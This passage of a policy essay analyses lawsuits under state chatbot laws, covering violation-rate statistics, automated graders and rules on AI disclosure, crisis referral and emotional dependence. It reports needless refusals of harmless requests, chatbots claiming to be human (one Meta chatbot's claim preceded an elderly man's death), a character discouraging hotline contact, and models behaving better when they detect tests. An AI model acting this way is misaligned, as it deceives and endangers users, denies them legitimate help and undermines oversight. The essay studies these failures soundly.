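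Apart from the wiretap claims, private AI litigation does not yet look serial. Tech Justice Law's 16 suits against OpenAI are few compared with the more than 1,000 ADA cases that each of the busiest firms has filed. They also allege severe, distinct injuries to different people. A lawyer has to study months of conversations and prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is expensive and cannot be done from a template. If these suits succeed, they should give companies a stronger reason to prevent catastrophic failures than minor ones.

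The small number of SB 243 claims is weak evidence about the future, because the law has been in force for less than a year. Illinois passed its biometric law in 2008, and hardly anyone used it until 2015. Filings surged after the state's supreme court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that plaintiffs did not have to show harm beyond the violation itself. False patent marking suits also multiplied after one ruling on how to count offenses.

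California's SB 243 is the most likely of the three chatbot laws to attract serial suits. California has about nine times as many people as Oregon, a broader definition of a companion chatbot, and law firms that already make a living from $4,000 access claims. Oregon's law comes second. It offers nearly the same reward and will soon be the only one of the three with a fixed minimum for breaches of its rules on minors. Washington's law is the least likely by a wide margin because it sets no fixed sum.

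The easiest target for lawsuits under SB 243 is probably its least important duty, the warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Operators must show it to every user, and a screenshot can prove that it is missing. A company can also comply by adding one sentence. The requirement to show an injury currently protects operators from hundreds of such claims, because a missing warning seldom causes one. If California's courts decide that the violation is injury enough, as the Illinois court did, these suits would quickly become profitable.

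## What tests of AI models can prove

A screenshot can prove that a chatbot company left out a required warning, because every user sees the same page. Most duties in the chatbot laws concern what the system says in conversation, which is harder to test because its answers vary. One transcript proves that a violation occurred but not how often violations occur. A doorway, by contrast, is the same width every day for everyone who measures it, and every bottle in a batch carries the same label.

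### Why the answers vary

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same type of response (refusal, partial help or full help). Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, the type of response varied for 5% to 12% of requests, though some of these changes were the grader's mistakes. Larger commercial models may be steadier, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7% of the time when asked again.

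The user's wording can matter even more. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked about 750 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. The researchers then put those questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion. The share of answers in which the model said it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The rest included evasions as well as claims to be human. The phrasing of the question explained 26% of the variation in disclosure, and the choice of model explained 18%.

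The company that deploys a model also affects the result, through hidden instructions called a system prompt. When the researchers added one sentence telling the best models never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Instructions can also raise disclosure. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), 16 open models played professionals such as neurosurgeons and answered questions about their expertise. Telling them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A test of the underlying model is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular company's chatbot obeys a disclosure rule.

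### How many conversations a tester needs

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. If *r* is the violation rate and *n* the number of conversations, the chance of recording at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

With 3,000 conversations, this is 1 − 0.9995^3,000, or about 78%. A tester would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance.

| Conversations tested | Rate of 1 in 2,000 | Rate of 1 in 20,000 | Rate of 1 in 200,000 |
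|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | 78% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 78% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no violations in 3,000 test conversations rules out only violation rates above about 1 in 1,000. A system that violates the rule once in 1,000 conversations on average would still pass such a test 5% of the time, and one that violates it once in 2,000 would pass 22% of the time.

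A single violation in 3,000 conversations is a poor guide to the violation rate, because it is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 120,000. To estimate a rate of 1 in 2,000 to within about 20%, a tester would need roughly 100 violations, and so about 200,000 conversations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

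As the table shows, a company that cuts its violation rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 lowers its chance of being caught by a 3,000-conversation test from 78% to 14%. But a tester who runs 300,000 conversations will almost certainly catch it at either rate. If one recorded violation is enough for a claim and every claim settles for about the same amount, cheap mass testing removes the incentive to improve unless the company can get close to zero violations. Tying the payment to the number of violations restores that incentive.

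### From violations to damages

If a model violates a rule in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, a company handling 10 million conversations a day would commit 5,000 violations daily. The California and Oregon laws set a minimum of $1,000 per violation, so the company would owe at least $5 million a day if every violation were actionable.

An injury requirement reduces the $5 million because most violations may injure nobody. Someone who opened an app knowing it was a chatbot loses little if it later claims to be human. If one violation in 500 caused an injury that a court accepted, ten people a day could sue and the minimum damages would be $10,000. The $5 million is an upper limit for this example, but the full amount would apply again if a court ruled that the violation is itself an injury.

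The same requirement may keep testers from suing, although they are best able to measure violations. Their results could still help a deceived user's lawyer show that the deception was not an isolated incident.

### Tests against written rules

Most published tests measure compliance with model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Many rules in these specs resemble AI conduct rules, although the specs are not laws.

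In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each rule, 2,360 in all, and other models judged the answers. When each developer's own model was the judge, Anthropic scored 82% on its own rules, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The researchers selected prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer failures.

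OpenAI later published its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results on 596 prompts, mostly simple everyday requests. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and between 80% and 89% for five later models. Guo and Wolfe warned against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. A plaintiff therefore could not count violations by multiplying the best model's 11% failure rate by OpenAI's daily traffic.

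Two studies from November 2026 come closer to testing the law itself. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents, including three AI transparency laws. A chatbot could obey or break only about a third of the rules in those laws in a single response. Many of the others bind the company, for example by requiring it to design a system in a certain way, so talking to the chatbot cannot show whether the company complied. On the testable rules, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.46 out of 1 for the transparency laws and 0.71 for company specs.

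The same study shows how much a model's violation rate depends on what the tester counts. GPT-4o violated the strictest rules in OpenAI's spec in 36% of individual tests, but it broke 71% of those rules at least once. Both figures are accurate, and a plaintiff's lawyer would likely cite the higher one.

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned each of 65 court cases about people who gave legal advice without a license into a scenario with three requests, such as drafting a document, and gave these to 23 models. Of 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained advice or work that the courts had reserved for lawyers, with rates ranging from 20% to 89% by model. Whether software can break the rule against unlicensed practice at all is disputed, and OpenAI argues in a pending case that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. But the method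 is promising for other rules, because each test can be traced to a decision in which a judge explained what was wrong.

Some rules conflict, so no answer can comply with all of them. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports five confirmed contradictions in OpenAI's spec. One rule is that the model should leave alone any text the user did not ask it to change, and another is that code should run without errors. If a user supplies faulty code and asks only for added comments, the model must break one of these rules. The language model that searched for contradictions reported 13, but people rejected most of them.

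Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems on a larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, and 12 leading models gave substantially different answers to over 70,000 of them. On the requests where OpenAI's five models disagreed most with one another, all five were much more likely to fail the company's spec together. When every model fails, the rule itself may be the problem. A company sued under a similarly unclear statute would have a good argument that it could not have known what to do.

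### Whether to trust an automated grader

Reading 26,910 responses by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models as graders. They usually report agreement between graders as kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two graders each approve 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

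| Study | What the graders decided | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest* | Whether the model said it was an AI | Automated grader and humans | 0.90 |
| Escher and colleagues | Whether the response was legal advice | Two humans | 0.78 |
| Escher and colleagues | Same | Automated grader and each human | 0.62 and 0.59 |
| Larsen | Whether the model refused a harmful request | Two automated graders | 0.62 |
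| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the response followed OpenAI's spec | Three automated graders | 0.42 |

People and AI graders agreed most on the plainest question, whether a chatbot called itself an AI. The studies used different graders and samples, so this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that they would agree less about whether a chatbot respected a long list of principles. OpenAI found in 2025 that people agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked answers by how well they fit OpenAI's spec.

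A grader can also apply a rule too literally. The rule for emergencies in OpenAI's spec was to offer a disclaimer and generic advice. The graders used by Ahmed and colleagues failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation could save a life.

The grading method can change the result a great deal. In the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, Zhang and colleagues found that all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote of three graders, but 49.4% of the time if one grader's objection was enough. Rhodes and Singer regraded stored answers with models from two other companies and found that one model's score varied by as much as 0.22, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Automated grading therefore gives better evidence of which chatbots are more compliant than of whether any of them meets a fixed standard.

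As with website scanners, false positives matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a grader catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of compliant conversations. In 3,000 conversations with a true violation rate of 1 in 2,000, it would flag about 30 compliant conversations and one or two real violations. The measured rate would be about 21 times the true rate. These errors would not prevent a suit over a single conversation, because a lawyer who needs only one real violation can read all the flagged transcripts in an afternoon. But the unchecked total would badly mislead a court that used it to set damages.

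### Violations that the tester provoked

A tester who wants a violation can pressure a chatbot in ways that few users would. The transcript proves that the system can break the rule, but it is weak evidence that ordinary users are at risk. In *RealityTest*, people tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems in only about 3% of their questions.

Rhodes and Singer tested each rule with a plain request and with an adversarial one. GPT-4o's score was 0.21 lower on the adversarial requests, while the scores of two Claude models did not fall. A company has a reasonable defense if its chatbot fails only under unusual pressure, but not if it fails on plain requests.

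Some provoked violations are still worth considering. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that a claim of urgency led every tested model to break rules, and customers are often in a hurry. A suicidal teenager may return to the same subject for weeks, so persistent pressure is a realistic test of a rule meant to protect such a user. The value of a test depends on whether someone the rule protects might plausibly have had the same conversation. A court can judge that only if the tester produces the whole conversation, including any instructions given at the start.

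### Estimating rates from real conversations

Test prompts can't reveal the violation rate in actual use unless they resemble what users type. Developers have a large advantage because they hold the real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model's answers in place of the old ones. The company compared the predicted rates of about 20 kinds of bad behavior with the rates it saw after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been predicted as 15. The method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which could still occur nearly 50 times in 10 million messages.

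Replayed conversations also reduce the error that can arise because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 classified traditional tests as tests almost every time, but it classified only about 5% of replayed conversations as tests, the same as for real ones.

Outsiders can make surprisingly accurate predictions from public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. They were much worse for behavior involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll both work for OpenAI, which supplied the private data needed to check the predictions. An outsider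 testing another company's chatbot would not have that data.

Other methods estimate rare behavior from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 900 samples to predict the worst risks among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes deliberately making unsafe versions of a model, so that harmful answers are common enough to count, and then correcting for the change. Such estimates might guide an investigation, but a tenfold error is too large for calculating damages per violation.

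### Why versions and logs matter

A test result can go out of date without anyone noticing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers change models and safety policies without changing the name customers use to access the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) adds that providers reserve the right to do this in their terms of use, and that nothing in an old test result shows it has expired. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports dramatic changes in the behavior of two OpenAI models between mid-August and early October. It also found that the ChatGPT app behaved very differently from the same model reached through the programming interface, which most large tests use.

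A deliberate policy change can have the same effect. Anthropic removed a warning against legal advice from its published principles in January 2026. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave prohibited advice at a rate 36 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, released the previous October. The two models differ in other ways, so the new policy may not explain the whole gap. Providers also retire some models within months, so a plaintiff could be unable to repeat a test before trial.

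Good records solve part of this problem. A tester should keep the full conversation, the date, the product and version, and any settings, and should also record how many conversations produced no violation. That count is the most informative number, and a tester who runs 3,000 conversations but shows the court only the worst one leaves it out.

The company's records matter as much, because they can show whether a user's transcript is genuine and what the chatbot told everyone else. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an advice chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day. Its operator did not record the temperature setting used for each answer, so if two users received contradictory advice, nobody could later explain why. Staff reviewed 50 answers a day. If one answer in 2,000 broke a rule, the chatbot would commit six violations a day, but the reviewers would see one only about every 40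 days. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. A law requiring operators to keep version records would help honest defendants as well as plaintiffs.

### Permission to test

AI companies' terms of use can forbid the tests that would reveal violations. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reported that terms written to stop malicious users also restricted safety research, and that companies enforced them by suspending accounts. Some companies protected people who looked for security flaws, but not those doing other good-faith research. The paper proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test responsibly.

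These restrictions affect which rules get tested. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that providers prohibit. Nearly all were in company specs, which contain many rules about dangerous material. Outside tests may therefore be least likely to cover the rules whose violation would do the most harm.

Companies' promises to protect good-faith research might not cover a serial plaintiff, who tests in order to collect a settlement. Companies would have reason to exclude such people, so a legislature that relies on private suits would probably have to protect them itself. In return, it could reasonably limit the number of conversations, for example, ban testers from keeping other users' data, or require them to disclose every test.

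Companies could also publish their own results. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan recommends that developers report how well released models follow their specs and compile a list of serious violations, which would help outsiders judge whether an incident was isolated. He acknowledges that developers might respond by making their rules vaguer or dropping the difficult ones. Private suits would give them more reason to do so. A company that reported 99.95% compliance with a disclosure law would be admitting to 5,000 violations in every 10 million conversations, so its lawyers would probably advise it not to measure compliance.

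## Predictions for three kinds of AI rule

Chatbot laws and bills combine three duties: to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to help, and not to manipulate users or make them emotionally dependent. Private suits would probably enforce disclosure fairly well and crisis referral mainly where someone has been hurt. They would enforce the ban on manipulation badly.

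| | Disclosure | Crisis referral | Manipulation and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely defendants | Companion apps and, under broad laws, small businesses | Large developers and companion apps | Large developers and popular companion apps |
| How plaintiffs find violations | Screenshots and scripted questions | Chat logs after an injury | Logs, company documents and whistleblowers |
| A careful company's chance of a claim | Very low for a fixed notice, higher for what the chatbot says | Near certain for the largest companies, low for small ones | High for any popular companion app |
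| Likely settlement | About $5,000 to $20,000 | Confidential and probably large | Unpredictable |
| Likely response | A notice on every chatbot | Hotline messages for everyone, and refusals | Excluding minors or removing features |
| Closest precedent | Website access suits and Proposition 65 | False Claims Act | Texas's SB 8 |
| Resemblance | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

The dollar figures and chances are rough estimates, since no private suit has yet tested most of these duties.

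### Developers and the companies that rent their models

Unlike a restaurant owner, who can repave the parking lot, a company that offers a chatbot often rents the underlying model and cannot retrain it. Suppose 5,000 small companies rent a model that occasionally claims to be human. Plaintiffs could collect $10,000 from each, or $50 million in all, without anyone changing the model. The developer could fix the fault for all 5,000, much as manufacturers reformulated products nationwide because of Proposition 65. But a lawyer who relies on quick settlements would rather sue the small companies, because the developer can afford to fight.

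Lawsuits could still put pressure on the developer through its customers. Some manufacturers dropped suppliers that would not change their formulas, and a company that keeps getting sued could switch to another model. This works only if the company can tell which model is safer, which is another reason to publish test results.

Small companies can also reduce risky replies from a model they rent by adding instructions. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts by people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, then added instructions, developed with clinicians, on how to acknowledge distress, check for immediate danger and suggest support. The instructions alone significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. On posts from a Reddit forum, an automated grader had flagged 18% to 64% of replies as risky, depending on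 the model. It flagged about 2% to 3% when the models had both the instructions and labels describing each post's themes. Any company that rents a model could copy the instructions at almost no cost, though the study used single posts, so it doesn't show how well they hold up over weeks of conversation.

Large developers also have the advantage of being able to influence the rules themselves. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A small company has little hope of doing that and may struggle even to keep track of the bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states this year.

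### Disclosing that the user is talking to an AI

A disclosure rule exposes more companies to suits if it covers more kinds of chatbots. California's chatbot laws exempt customer service bots, so the main targets there are companion apps and some general-purpose assistants. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law written for three advocacy groups, has no such exemption. It applies to anyone who makes a chatbot available, which would include a shoe shop with a chat window. The shop's chatbot would have to give notice before its first message, every hour after that and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person.

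The bill also declares that a missing notice is an injury in itself. Federal judges could still reject such claims, but plaintiffs could sue in state court. A tester could check hundreds of shops from home, as Deborah Laufer did with hotel websites, and support each claim with a screenshot. Given this close similarity, we can expect serial suits under a broad law with fixed damages.

A rule requiring a fixed notice would produce few mistaken claims because both sides can see whether the notice is there. A rule about how a chatbot answers when asked if it is human is riskier for the company, because a persistent tester could catch even a chatbot that very rarely claims to be human. The company may then face a valid claim despite having taken every reasonable precaution.

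Settlements would consist mostly of legal fees. If each side would spend $10,000 on a case that the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the earlier formula gives a settlement of $9,900 under California's $1,000 minimum. The model bill allows $5,000 in total for all of a user's disclosure claims, which would raise the settlement to $13,500. Some of the busiest Proposition 65 enforcers averaged about that much per settlement in 2018.

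Most companies would respond by putting a notice on every chatbot. The notice states a plain fact, so it should survive a First Amendment challenge. But it may not help someone the chatbot later deceives. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, describes a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems who set out to meet a Meta chatbot he had been messaging. It had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and had given him an address. He fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries.

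Notice and cure is the best choice for this rule, with a cap of one fixed award per user. The warning letter should go to both the developer and the company that rents the model, so that one repair can end the problem everywhere. People who suffer a real loss should still be able to recover all of it.

The strongest objection, which Bagenstos raised about the ADA, is that nobody has a reason to send warnings if the recipient pays nothing. Companies could also ignore the rule until a letter arrives. A legislature could address both problems by making the recipient pay a small fixed fee for a correct letter and allowing only one free repair. If a company has a 10% chance of receiving a letter each year, a $500 fee gives it a $50 yearly incentive to comply in advance. That is too little to pay for a wheelchair ramp, but it is probably enough to get a company to add one sentence.

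### Referring suicidal users to help

Most of the important suits over crisis referral would come from families, with chat logs as evidence. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency have contacted Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first wrongful-death cases against AI companies. A lawyer with that many possible clients can choose the strongest cases, as the successful specialist firms did under the False Claims Act. As in Medicare fraud cases, the stakes are high and the records are detailed. But no government office investigates these claims first, and proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is harder than proving that a hospital sent a false bill.

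Outsiders can find some violations before anyone is hurt. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls testing a character called "Angel to Dead." The character acted offended when the journalists said they wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. Prosecutors and families could cite results like this.

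A careful company will still miss some cases. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians found 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that Ash's separate safety software had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

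At that rate, a service with a million conversations a month would miss about 150. The law may not treat every miss as a violation, because California requires a protocol rather than perfect results. But a fixed payment for each miss would be a crude penalty. In one of the three cases, the user wrote afterward that the conversation had made the urge to self-harm go away.

A company's cheapest protection is to have its chatbot show a hotline number to anyone who mentions death or sadness, because a missed crisis could lead to an enormous claim and a needless referral costs the company almost nothing. These referrals resemble the blanket warnings under Proposition 65, but a company could go further and have its chatbot stop the conversation.

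### Whether chatbots already refuse too much

Some chatbots already respond this way. When Goel and colleagues tested models without special instructions, Phi-4-mini, a small model, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts and Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%, while most of the others almost always engaged. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the model it tested seemed to withdraw as users revealed more risk factors, which is when they may need the conversation most.

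Stamatis and colleagues' results suggest a tradeoff between avoiding harmful answers and answering harmless questions. Ash, a mental health app, gave harmful answers to 0.4% of prompts about self-harm and suicide, compared with 12% to 44% for three GPT-5 models. But it directly answered only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered about half. Ash's maker may be right to accept this tradeoff for a mental health app, but a general assistant that did the same would withhold harmless information from many people.

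Refusals are much less common in everyday use. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Some of those refusals may have been warranted.

Tests designed to provoke needless refusals give mixed results. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of them. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests, they refused 15% to 45%. Developers may have reduced needless refusals generally, or mainly for the kinds of questions in the older test.

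The widest differences are in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same protein-design requests, some involving dangerous pathogens and others ordinary human proteins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at separating risky requests from harmless ones, and no better at catching the risky ones. More caution can therefore make a model less useful without making it safer.

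None of these studies compared refusals before and after a company faced lawsuits. The biology refusals probably reflect fear of bioweapons, and developers also worry about bad publicity and harming people. The studies show that companies can easily make chatbots too cautious, but they are not evidence that lawsuits have caused this caution.

### A safe harbor for crisis referral

For crisis referral rules, the best option is a safe harbor based on a measured violation rate. A company that kept both missed crises and needless refusals below set limits would owe no fixed damages. The limit on refusals is essential because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss anything sad. Families would keep the right to sue for actual harm.

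The measurement would take a fairly large sample. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how the software had classified them. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash offered help in all six, but a sample that small is consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than 5% of such cases, reviewers would need to examine about 60 and find no misses. Since these cases made up 1% of conversations, reviewers would have to read about 6,000 conversations, which would take 500 hours at five minutes each.

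A large developer can easily afford that, but most small companies can't. The developer should therefore measure a particular version of its model with a standard set of crisis instructions. A company that rents the model could share the protection if it kept those instructions, but would lose it if it removed them to make its characters more dramatic.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows where to set the limits. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that most evaluations of crisis detection use simple measures of correct classification. Few report how many real cases a system catches and how many false alarms it raises at a clinically relevant threshold. A company could also tune its chatbot to pass the official test. Regulators could reduce that risk by sampling real conversations and changing the sample each time. Their first limits would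 probably be wrong, but the mistake would affect only fixed damages, so a family with a strong case would lose little.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI is the clearest case of a company restricting a chatbot after lawsuits. In October 2025, after several suits had accused it of endangering children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). State attorneys general later cited 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Meta also barred minors from its AI chatbots (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*).

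The lawsuits probably influenced the decision, but Character.AI was also under pressure from regulators, and states were passing new chatbot laws. The suits were about deaths and serious injuries, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond to hundreds of $1,000 claims. But they support the prediction that a company will stop serving a group of users when it can't make the product reliably safe for them.

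A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the restriction still let minors use a feature called Stories, which included explicit and romantic scenarios. A group of 40 attorneys general objected that the limits were voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

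A new owner became a real possibility when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. But the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from the news site 404 Media, puts its computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

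California has since given companies more reason to stop serving minors. Eichen and Leong explain that under Adam's Law, a company that identifies and excludes minors must check ages and publish its method, but avoids nearly all the other new duties, including the audits. Some companies will surely exclude teenagers to avoid those duties. Whether that is good for teenagers depends on how harmful companion chatbots are to them, which the law does not settle.

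### Manipulation and emotional dependence

A ban on fostering emotional dependence is the hardest rule to enforce fairly because dependence is hard to define. Under the model bill by Winters and colleagues, a user is dependent if the chatbot is a primary source of emotional support. Signs of this include distress at the prospect of losing access, but many people would say they were upset about losing a service they liked.

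Even when a user really is dependent on a chatbot, the chatbot may not have caused the dependence. Browning cites a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of American college students. Lonely people are probably more likely to choose such apps, so a plaintiff cannot rely on the high rate of loneliness among users to prove that the app caused it. More than 63% of the students said the app had reduced their loneliness or anxiety.

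An experiment would provide better evidence. A company could randomly give some users a chatbot that begs them not to leave and others one that says goodbye, then compare how the two groups behave a month later. This would work much like a paired housing test. Companies may already run such experiments when they test new features, but outsiders rarely see the results. Plaintiffs would therefore rely mainly on internal documents, whistleblowers and long chat logs, which are expensive to obtain and interpret.

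A company could not easily prove that it had complied, so any popular companion app could expect claims. Small claims might settle for less than the cost of a defense, and a few severe ones for millions. If the law also set high fixed damages, the safest response would be to exclude minors or remove companion features. Texas clinics similarly cut back services under SB 8, although the comparison is weak because they knew which procedures the law prohibited. A less cautious company might add an hourly reminder to take a break but keep the messages that beg users to stay.

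Public enforcement alone is the best choice for this design rule. Officials can demand records of a company's internal experiments, consider the app's benefits and, unlike a plaintiff paid per violation, ignore harmless breaches. Winters and colleagues' bill also leaves its design rule to public enforcers and tells the attorney general to define how companies measure dependence. But a separate provision makes companies liable for any injury their chatbots cause, even if they took all reasonable care. This liability could drive companies out of the market almost as effectively as a bounty. Ordinary negligence and product liability claims would be a safer way to compensate people who are seriously hurt.

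State officials have already begun to act. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it used flattery and imitation of human emotion to build dependence, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that Meta agreed in August to major limits on how minors use Instagram and Facebook. It is too early to know whether the limits help children, but a single settlement can change a product's design for every child who uses it.

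The strongest objection to relying on officials is that they may do nothing. The Justice Department left many disability complaints unopened, and AI companies have the money to lobby for weak rules and lenient enforcement. But the department had millions of buildings to oversee, while a small number of developers supply most of the AI models in use, so a few well-chosen cases could cover much of the market. States can also hire private lawyers, as Kentucky did for its suit against Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state's lawyers come from a firm that played a leading role in the opioid litigation. If officials failed to act after several years, a legislature could allow private suits for injunctions and require public review of every settlement.
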